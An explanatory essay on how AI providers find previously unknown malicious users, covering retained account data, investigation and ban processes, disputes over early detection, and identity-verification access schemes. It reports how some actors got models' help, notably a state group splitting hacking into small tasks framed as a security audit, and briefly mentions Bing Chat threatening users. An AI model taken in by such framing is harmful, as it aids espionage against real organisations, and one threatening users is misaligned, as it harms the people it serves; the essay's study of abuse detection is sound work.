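# Finding unknown malicious users of AI services before they do visible harm

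## What an AI company can see, and what makes an actor unknown

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, employ investigators who look for hackers, propagandists, fraudsters and weapons developers among their users. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. Its threat intelligence team investigates misuse and works out who is behind it. When the team finds a malicious user, it closes the accounts and sometimes publishes the case. OpenAI had been publishing such reports for two years when *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came out.

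Governments, security firms or groups of journalists already had files on some of the people in these reports, and investigators can search for those people. They have little evidence about the others except their behaviour on the service, so finding them depends a good deal on how much of that behaviour the provider sees.

### What a provider holds on an account

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026, the company collects a ChatGPT user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also collects prompts and uploaded files, and logs the network address of each connection, the browser and device, the country and time zone, and the dates and times of use. It may also receive information from "trusted security and safety partners", so its first information about a user can come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers much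 the same data, including the model's answers and the user's phone number and internet service provider.

A newer kind of record comes from tool calls, the requests a model sends to other programs when it acts for the user, such as to run a command, open a file or send a message. Since July 2026, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy has described what data goes to a connected service during a task and what comes back, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Tool calls matter to an investigator because they are actions. A question about how to scan a network could come from a student, but a series of commands that scans a ministry's mail servers is harder to explain away. This record is still limited. ThePrint notes that once Claude passes data to a connected app, the outside service handles it under its own privacy policy.

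Actors can fake most of the account and connection details around a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes users who hid behind VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), registered with foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts. Some used stolen API keys, the passwords software uses to call a model, so their activity appeared under the rightful owner's name. The conversation itself is harder to disguise because the actor needs the model to understand the task. For example, the users of three Iranian propaganda accounts got around Anthropic's block on Iran, then told Claude their institutions and roles.

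An AI company doesn't keep everything it can see. For business customers who reach Claude through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model, Anthropic by default deletes prompts and answers within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The most relevant exception is for chats flagged by classifiers, programs trained to label messages or conversations by kind of misuse. Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. So if no classifier flagged an API customer's chats, an investigator who gets a tip about that customer in the third month afterward will usually find account details but no conversations.

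Some customers get a stricter contract term, zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request. At OpenAI, the text stays out of the abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, while some serious risks may show only across several. It was testing a system to spot those patterns without keeping the data. What a provider can see also depends partly on what its customers will accept. At the time, Anthropic was requiring 30 days' retention from businesses that wanted two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Business customers pushed back, and Anthropic dropped the requirement,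 according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

The largest gap in what an AI company can see is what happens after the output leaves its service. Anthropic states that it loses visibility into influence operations (efforts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them) once they are live. It then relies on public reporting, data from other platforms and its own research in open sources. OpenAI had the same problem with a romance scam run from Cambodia. The scammers' messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

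A provider also cannot see work that an actor does by hand or on another company's model. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

### From lead to ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes nearly the same work in four: "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose".

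Detection produces a lead, the first piece of information that makes an investigator look at an account. Anthropic's leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds user reports and names four automated methods: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Blocklists and hash-matching can find only what somebody has already listed, while a classifier can also find new examples of a kind of misuse that somebody has described.

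OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that in cases of possible violence, trained human reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They dismiss it, act on it or pass it up for a fuller investigation. The context matters because much of what malicious users ask for looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls in a gray zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

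The investigators work outwards from the first account using indicators, which are traces that they and others can search for, such as a web domain, a network address or an account name. In one of Anthropic's cases, shared hosting linked about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single Claude account.

Attribution, working out who is behind the activity, can be partial. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators judged that one group of accounts probably came from China because the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and used vocabulary typical of people in the Chinese public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for, but banned the accounts anyway. A provider that knows a user broke its rules can close the account without knowing who the user is.

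Disruption usually means a ban. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Those bans cover violations of several policies, including the one on which countries may use Claude, and there were too many for a team to have put each account through a six-step investigation. The threat reports contain a tiny selection, which Anthropic describes as its most notable and novel cases. The total number of bans is therefore almost no guide to how many previously unknown actors the company has found.

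The team uses what it learns to improve the classifiers and other safeguards, often by adding a behavioural signature, which is a recurring pattern in how an actor uses a model. The pattern may persist when the actor changes accounts. One fake-news operator in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expected more accounts and built detections based on the operator's habits. Finally, the provider may share its findings with governments, other companies and the public. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

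Anthropic (2025) calls its intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that its standard large-scale detection misses. However, when a provider uses old cases to build new safeguards, it gets better mainly at recognising those cases when they recur, which is only one of the things people mean by finding unknown actors.

### Three meanings of "unknown"

A previously unknown actor, in the strict sense, is a person or group that no company, government or researcher was tracking when the provider's first lead appeared. The provider therefore has no indicators to search for or signature to match.

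A tracked actor may also turn up on a new account. The company then has to recognize that it already knows the user, from details that match earlier activity, such as the payment card, an odd template or working hours.

The method may also be new, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI acknowledges, in a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, that it cannot predict every abusive use of its technology, and it has human investigators look for new trends. An actor and its method need not both be new. Anthropic remarks that the attacks in its September 2026 report were of familiar kinds (stolen credentials, unpatched devices, phishing), even where AI agents did most of the work. An intelligence service that others have watched for years can still invent a new method.

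An AI company may give a new label to an actor that is already known by another name. Anthropic gives each actor it observes abusing AI a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. Anthropic says the actor it calls GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a previously documented Russian espionage group.

These meanings can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose a provider bans a group that advertises holiday flats that do not exist. Its investigators notice that the group pastes every request from the same spreadsheet, with the same misspelt column heading, and they write a rule to detect this pattern. The group returns with ten accounts, using new names and payment cards, and the rule catches all ten within a day, before any advertisement goes out.

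In the same week, two cousins with no record anywhere open one account and ask for help writing polite messages about a vet's bill. They send the messages to people who have lost pets, falsely claiming to have found the animals. Nothing in the requests looks odd, and the provider learns about the cousins from a newspaper two months later. Its next report can truthfully say that it stopped ten accounts before they did any harm, but all ten belonged to people it already knew about.

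### Visible harm and the stages of a campaign

Visible harm is damage outside the provider's service that a victim, investigator or journalist could notice. A secret theft of a ministry's mail counts from the day of the theft, even if the ministry finds out a year later. An alarming prompt is not visible harm by itself, whether or not the model answers it.

To say how early a provider caught someone, it helps to divide a campaign into five stages.

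| Stage | What the actor does | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses aims and targets, gathers background | Usually nothing |
| Building | Writes malware or scripts, registers websites, sets up false identities | New domains and idle accounts, if anyone looks |
| Testing | Tries the tools on the actor's own machines or accounts | Very little |
| First use | Sends the first message, post or attack to a real target | The target may notice |
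| Spread | Repeats it across more victims or a wider audience | Victims, platforms and journalists may all notice |

Visible harm can begin at first use but seldom begins earlier. A model's provider has an advantage in the earlier stages. Anthropic points out that a social media site usually first sees an influence operation when its posts are already circulating, while Anthropic may see the actor choose the targets and write the material.

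The stages overlap, especially in automated operations. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers in the same report researched software flaws, tested attack code in a lab and broke into live systems at the same time. The fairest way to judge how early a detection came is by the furthest stage any part of the campaign had reached. The time available for detection also depends on the type of operation. A network of fake news sites may need months to find readers, if it finds any, but one breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

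Companies can use "early" more loosely in their own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories of reach, starting with content confined to one community on one platform. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the network of 70 news sites early, before it could build an authentic audience, and puts it in Category Two. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, so the disruption came early in the campaign's spread but well after the campaign had been built.

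### Recall, precision and base rate

Recall is the share of malicious accounts that a detector flags. It is hard to measure because the calculation requires knowing how many malicious accounts went undetected, and threat reports describe the ones that were caught. Recall also depends on which actors are counted. In the example of the holiday-flat crew, the provider flagged nearly all the malicious accounts, so its overall recall was high, but its recall for previously unknown actors was zero.

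Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. A provider can estimate it by checking a sample of what it flagged. Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. For example, a rule loose enough to catch the cousins would also catch many honest people writing about vets' bills.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are malicious, and on the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags. When malicious accounts are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more innocent accounts than malicious ones, because there are so many more innocent accounts.

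## Two views of how far early detection reaches

Nobody can count the malicious accounts that a provider missed, so people who read the same threat reports disagree about how many previously unknown actors providers find in time. Investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies are well placed to find these actors because so much of the preparation for a campaign now happens on their models. Some security researchers and policy analysts are more doubtful. Taken together, their objections imply that providers mostly catch actors who were careless, whom somebody was already tracking, or who had already done damage.

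### The provider's vantage point

OpenAI set out its version of the argument in *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), which the news site CyberScoop credits to the investigators Nimmo and Flossman. The report draws on more than 20 operations that the company had disrupted that year. The actors most often used the model in the middle of their work, after they had obtained internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they had distributed finished posts or malware. Nimmo and Flossman call the companies that supply email and internet access "upstream" and the social networks "downstream", and place AI companies between the two.

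The AI company's middle position is useful because each company sees a different part of the work. If someone sets up a network of fake social media users, the email provider sees a customer open fifty mailboxes, which many businesses do. The social network sees what look like fifty people posting opinions. The AI company sees one person ask for biographies of fifty invented people. An operation that OpenAI named A2Z did something similar, using the company's models to write biographies for its accounts.

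In February 2025 OpenAI added that actors often use a model for several jobs at once, so the provider can connect activities that look separate from outside. One actor was writing short English comments against Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. The comments resembled the work of Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation with a long public record, and OpenAI says it might have attributed them to Spamouflage if it had seen nothing else. But the same actor was also producing long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Latin America then published. Some of the bylines named a Chinese company that nobody had publicly connected with deceptive posting before.

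Anthropic goes further in its September 2026 report, writing about influence operations that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". According to Anthropic, the early work produces signals that its systems are trained to detect, which "often lets us disrupt an operation before it ...".

The gain in time could be larger for weapons. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered secret weapons work from public sources and recovered hardware. Investigators can recover hardware only after it has been built, and often only after it has been fired. Guidance software is developed earlier, and Anthropic writes that as a model provider, "we can identify this activity ourselves". A rocket-building group in Yemen came back to Claude within hours of an apparently failed test to work out what had gone wrong. An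 outside investigator would probably not have learned that on the same day.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about biology, where it expects providers to keep learning things about threats that even governments don't know. One researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme had Claude help write the quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the toxins' identities vague, so Anthropic could learn more from the conversation than a reader could from the reports. The market research firm Forrester defends such disclosures in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, which holds that only the companies that run the models have this kind of visibility.

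Put in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A campaign takes preparation. Somebody has to plan it, write its messages or code its tools before it can reach a victim.
2. Actors do a good part of this preparation on a provider's model, where the provider can see it.
3. The preparation differs enough from innocent work for the provider to recognise it, even when the actor is new.
4. The provider notices it and acts before the launch.
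5. No victim, social network, email company or government would have noticed as early.

It follows that a provider can stop some campaigns before visible harm, including campaigns by previously unknown actors.

Campaigns need preparation almost by definition, but how long it takes is an empirical question, and AI is shortening the time. Everything else on the list is empirical, and the providers' own reports contain evidence on both sides.

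Early detection depends partly on how much of an actor's preparation reaches the model. OpenAI's finding that actors use AI in the middle of their work comes from actors it had caught, and others may behave differently. Even among caught actors, the planning often happens elsewhere, so the model's provider sees the writing but not the plan. A Russian operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic sent Claude reused templates and standing instructions, and Anthropic inferred from these that most of the planning had happened offline. A Kenyan operator had settled on the core political messages before opening Claude and mainly wanted them turned into batches of 50 tweets. These cases fit a trend that OpenAI reported in October 2025, in which the actors it banned were adding AI to the way they already worked rather than designing new operations around it.

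Malicious use is even harder to recognise in some fields. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods that probably went to Russian defence customers. Anthropic admits that each request seemed mundane. OpenAI addresses this problem by looking for patterns of behaviour, so detection depends less on the classifier and more on the records the company keeps and the people who read them.

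OpenAI has said from the start that an AI company's middle position helps only if the company has built the means to detect and investigate malicious use. With those means, it can act quickly. In 2024, OpenAI stopped an Israeli company from generating comments on India's elections less than 24 hours after the activity began. It also says that AI tools have cut some steps of its analysis from days to minutes.

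OpenAI's own description of AI companies as sitting in the middle qualifies the claim that nobody else would have noticed as early. It implies that email and internet companies had an earlier chance. But they lacked a reason for suspicion, since an actor who opens a mailbox does not have to explain what it is for.

A provider can miss most campaigns even if each step in early detection usually succeeds. As an invented example, suppose that 70 per cent of campaigns do enough of their preparation on the model, that 70 per cent of those look suspicious enough to recognise, and that the provider acts in time on 70 per cent of the ones it could recognise. It would then stop 34 per cent of campaigns before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic word their claims with some care. Anthropic writes "may" and "often", and OpenAI says its insights complement other defences but cannot replace them.

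### The sceptics' case

An investigator needs a reason to open one account out of many millions. The reason may be a tip from a victim, a social network or a security firm, in which case somebody has usually seen damage or already has a file on the actor. It may be a match with an indicator or behavioural signature that the provider stored from an earlier case. Or the user may state a criminal purpose or ask for something so blatant that a classifier flags it. A newcomer who has attacked nobody yet and asks only for ordinary-looking pieces of work gives the investigator none of these reasons. If these are the main ways investigators come to look at an account, the actors who matter most for early detection are the least likely to appear in a threat report.

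No single critic has made this whole argument. Its parts come from different people, many of whom were reacting to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic reported that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude for espionage. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the hackers split their work into small tasks and got Claude to help by presenting the work as a legitimate security audit. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. CyberScoop called the group previously unknown, and in that respect this was the kind of detection providers hope for, but it came after the first break-ins.

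Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a hacker who writes as djnn said the report had none of the web domains, file fingerprints, phishing email addresses and dates, or tool names that a threat report normally includes. SC Media, a trade publication, pointed out that Anthropic had not shown how it traced the group to China and that no government had publicly confirmed the link. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often the model had failed and how often people had stepped in.

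Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Only those partners could check the case. The complaint is somewhat weaker now, because Anthropic's September 2026 report includes domains and network addresses for many of its cases. These details help outsiders confirm that an operation existed, but they don't show how many others the company missed. Even a report that met all of djnn's requirements could leave that number unknown.

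Other critics asked what kind of actor gets caught. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a large American model when they had their own private ones. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have strong threat intelligence teams, so anyone misusing their models should expect detection. Saade told CyberScoop that a state group that wanted secrecy would "build something in-house", and she concluded that this one had wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. The security researcher known as The Grugq jokingly asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

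Saade's reasoning implies that as providers get better at detection, careful actors have more reason to go elsewhere, and the attackers who are still caught become less representative of attackers as a whole. A case from 2026 counts against the strong form of the claim, though. Anthropic caught the group it links to Midnight Blizzard using Claude at every point of its operations, and few people would call Russian state espionage unserious or think it was seeking publicity. The rest of the sceptics' description fits the case rather well, because security firms had tracked Midnight Blizzard for years and the group had already taken mail from at least eight organisations.

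The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, expected providers to lose sight of malicious users altogether. He wrote that threat reports offered a "brief window", because by the following year malicious actors would run models on their own machines, where no provider can watch. Schneier was too pessimistic about the timing, since Anthropic's 2026 report describes many actors who were still using a commercial model. Several of them, though, were also using private or local models. A Chinese researcher building software to target air defences ran a private model alongside Claude, and a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service was engineered with Claude but used local models in the finished product. In February 2026 OpenAI described Chinese influence operations that had hundreds of staff and relied on locally installed models. Actors who have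 stopped using commercial models entirely do not appear in these reports, so a steady supply of cases does not refute Schneier.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A company's motives have little bearing on whether its detection worked in a given case, but they matter more when it decides which cases to make public.

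### Who gets onto the list

Threat reports include only actors the provider caught and cases it then chose to publish. Neither selection is random, and the two can bias the reports in opposite directions.

Suppose that 100 malicious groups use a model in a year, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. The provider catches half of the careless groups (40) and one in 20 of the careful ones (1). It then publishes its ten most interesting cases, including the careful group. One group in ten in the report is careful, compared with one in 41 of the groups caught and one in five of all the groups. Readers can't work out either of the last two figures from the ten cases, or tell that 19 careful groups are still active. A provider that had only one careful group among its users, and caught it, could have published the same ten cases.

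Even large ban counts do not show recall, the share of abuse that a provider detects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, builds an index of AI incidents partly from company disclosures, including Anthropic's ban figures. It warns that companies which invest more in detection uncover more violations. If a provider bans twice as many accounts as it did the year before, abuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. This bias is tolerable for the paper's purpose because it makes AI look more dangerous than it is, while the paper's main result is that incidents are falling relative to use. It is a bigger problem for estimating recall, which requires knowing the total amount of abuse, including what was never detected.

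*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) focuses mainly on the publisher's choice of what to disclose. It argues that a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, because the evidence is not a fair sample. One of its examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. The episode was widely known, yet Microsoft never published a report on it. The temptation to say nothing about an embarrassing failure must be greater when it involves a malicious user whom nobody outside the company has noticed.

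Forrester is sympathetic to the providers but calls their reports marketing. Companies hesitate to buy AI they do not trust, and a report that the provider detected the activity, intervened and stopped it gives them some reassurance. Most case studies do end that way, but they also contain details that a pure advertisement would have left out. For example, Anthropic reports that one operator it had banned was back within days, and that a network of fake dating apps got Claude to stay in character in effectively every exchange the company sampled.

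Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", so they give only limited support to either view. The discovery of the Russian espionage group doesn't show that the company's usual finds are as impressive. Many of the published actors had already done harm, but that harm may be why their cases were published. A provider that bans two people who had only made a plan may have prevented harm, but it has little to report. Early finds may therefore be more common than the reports suggest.

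### Carelessness and skill

Anthropic also concedes, in its discussion of biological misuse, that overt malicious intent is "often evidence that a particular actor is not all that sophisticated". Skilled actors can present dangerous work as ordinary research, because the knowledge that helps to make a weapon may also help to make a vaccine. Some researchers may not even know that they are contributing to a weapon. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. If those scientists had used a chatbot, even a perfect detector of bad intentions would not have flagged most of their conversations.

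Unlike a sceptic, Anthropic concludes from this that work that looks harmless request by request can still show clear warning signs when an investigator sees it in context. It says these are the cases it chose to publish. The context is often who the user works for. In one exercise, the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this can find a previously unknown scientist, but only if their employer is on the list of institutions.

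An actor who writes excellent malware can still be bad at hiding, so carelessness is easy to mistake for a lack of skill. One French-speaking member of the criminal collective ShinyHunters ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets, but exposed the network address of its server. OpenAI describes a China-linked group as technically competent but unsophisticated. Its members discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic, then protected it with a simple fixed key. AI may be widening the gap between actors' technical skill and their ability to hide. Anthropic finds that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, since a lone activist can now do what used to take a team. A model can supply the technical skill while its user still makes beginner's mistakes about secrecy, and those mistakes help investigators.

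A careless user can also be previously unknown. If someone with no record anywhere opens an account and announces a plan to defraud pensioners, a classifier could catch that person on the first day. The sceptics can accept that providers find plenty of newcomers like this. They need to show that careful newcomers exist in some number and cause a large share of the harm. The providers need to show that investigators can find careful newcomers too, or that there are few of them. Both sides are making claims about people who are mostly absent from the published record.

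### What one would expect to find

The two views lead to different expectations about cases that outsiders can examine.

| | If the vantage point works as the providers hope | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of leads | The provider's own systems, often from behaviour that matches no earlier case | Tips from outside, matches with earlier cases, or blatant requests |
| Stage at disruption | Planning, building or testing | First use or spread |
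| Finds by outsiders | Rare, and mostly of actors the provider had already banned | Regular, including campaigns the provider had not noticed on its own model |

Leads are harder to sort by origin than the table implies. Anthropic often writes that it found an operation through its "internal investigations", a phrase that covers both inquiries that began with an unexplained pattern in the data and inquiries that began with a newspaper article. Even a lead from the provider's own detection tools may rest on a signature from an older case. The strongest support for the providers' argument would come from cases where the company says what first drew its attention and where that trigger did not depend on earlier knowledge of the actor.

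How early providers disrupt misuse probably depends on the kind of misuse, since some kinds leave investigators far more time than others. The providers could be right about propaganda and weapons software while the sceptics are right about hacking. An average over all published cases would hide this difference. The earliest disruptions are also the hardest to assess, because when a provider bans someone at the planning stage, nobody can be sure the plan would have led to anything.

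Cases found by outsiders have the advantage that the provider does not choose them, but they are biased in other ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases from volunteers and the media. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, this underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. A shortage of cases found by outsiders could therefore mean that journalists have lost interest.

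Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an operation used AI, let alone whose. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that a group it tracks as UTA0388 was using language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions in them, but cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive, The Stack reported. The same month OpenAI disclosed that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that group's. In at least one case, the email address behind an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity could infer from outside that the hackers were using a model, but connecting them to ChatGPT required OpenAI's account records. Unless a provider checks its records and publishes the result, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it missed a campaign or the campaign never used its model.

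## Two views that would rely less on detection: verify users first, or monitor them less

Both sides in that dispute accept that providers should look for malicious users, but they disagree about how many the search finds. Under two other views, providers would rely less on the search. The first is that a provider should verify who users are before giving them its most dangerous capabilities, because their requests often don't reveal what they mean to do. The second is that searching everyone's conversations for a few offenders is disproportionate, even if it catches some of them.

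### Why requests reveal so little

Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A chemist who wanted the drug would ask a model many of the same questions as a poisoner who wanted the toxin.

Malicious intent is no easier to identify in computer security. A penetration tester breaks into a company's network at the company's request, using the same methods as a criminal, and the model may not have access to the contract that makes this legal. Sometimes the user has no bad intent at all. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine.

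Wherever a classifier sets the threshold for blocking this ambiguous material, it will misjudge some people. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it began allowing most everyday health questions, but it kept blocking questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. According to the company, this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

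In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic concluded that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The report described two researchers working on venoms and toxins whose work was largely unhindered by Anthropic's biology classifier, which was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic argued that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such highly technical work while preventing the harm, because nobody can reliably identify the user's intent.

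Vetting users could help a provider when it can't tell malicious requests from honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with growing a certain virus, and ten of them want to hurt somebody. If their requests look alike, the provider can refuse everyone, including 9,990 honest people, or help everyone, including the ten attackers. If it vets them first, it might refuse only 990 honest people and help only one attacker. Most people would probably prefer that to refusing or helping everyone, though it depends on how much damage one attacker can do.

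The provider in this example stopped nine previously unknown actors without having to identify them among the 999 people it turned down. This is the main attraction of verifying users first for anyone who accepts the sceptics' point about careful newcomers, because an attacker who never makes a mistake in a prompt can still fail to show a good reason for wanting the capability. But the nine are free to try another provider, and nobody has been warned about them.

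### How the current schemes work

"Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who a customer is, learn what the customer's business involves, and watch for transactions that don't fit. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out the chips used to train large models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Both proposals were aimed mainly at people who might build dangerous models. Trusted access schemes apply the same idea to people who use such models, by reserving risky capabilities for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

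In April 2025, an early verification scheme at OpenAI asked organisations for an identity document, much less than current schemes ask for. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that this verified the organisation but not its individual users, and that countering misuse also required profiling users and their behaviour.

An applicant to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first proves their identity. An individual shows a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and organisations vouch for the security of their accounts.

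Organisations that want help with offensive work, such as breaking into systems with permission, must also show that they do such work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to answer basic applications within two days and offensive ones within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its answers to the offensive ones. It reviews the highest tier with the US government.

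Approval relaxes the safeguards on certain models but does not remove them. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference remain prohibited in every tier, as does any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data and let people review its automated flags, so the scheme verifies users in addition to monitoring them.

OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Blue, and must be at least 18. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they also go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. In return, some models refuse fewer of their requests. The higher tier,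 Red, also reduces refusals by OpenAI's newest models and gives access to specialised cyber models, the strongest of which needs its own approval.

For biology, OpenAI grants special access through organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to show that the research fits the institution's mission. Applicants also promise to have controls against misuse by their own staff and to report any misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI released a more specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to select enterprise customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted version of its services after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

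Anthropic's biology scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is newer. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only to people and organisations in the cyber and life sciences programmes.

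| Scheme | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, description of work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of real testing work, and a promise that staff have had background checks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
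| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a joint review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | For individuals: identity, paid plan, hardware key | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its intended use | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised cyber models |
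| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, controls on staff | Use of its main models for approved research |

Anthropic also checks some people who have not applied for anything. Since 8 July 2026, its privacy policy has allowed it to ask consumer users for a government ID and a selfie, from which it may derive a template of their facial geometry. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that a company spokesperson said this applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Those users can appeal against the flag by completing the check. The Miami Herald pointed out that the policy's wording is broader than the spokesperson's description. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists routine "platform integrity checks" and access to certain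 capabilities among the possible triggers.

An identity check can show that a flagged user is a real person with a real passport, but not what they were planning. It probably works best against people who run many accounts, since each new account may need another face and another document.

### Who gets through and who is kept out

Fake accounts are cheap now. Operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of a platform serving virologists was using accounts registered under new identities within weeks of a ban. An ID check with a live selfie would have made all this slower and more expensive, but forged documents or paid stand-ins could still get past it.

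A stolen account poses a different problem because its owner has already passed the checks. The hardware keys stop a thief who has only the password, but not an owner who willingly shares access. Anthropic found one account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and verifying whoever opened it would have revealed little about those customers. Both companies forbid members to pass on their access without permission, but they have to monitor how members use that access to enforce the rule. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

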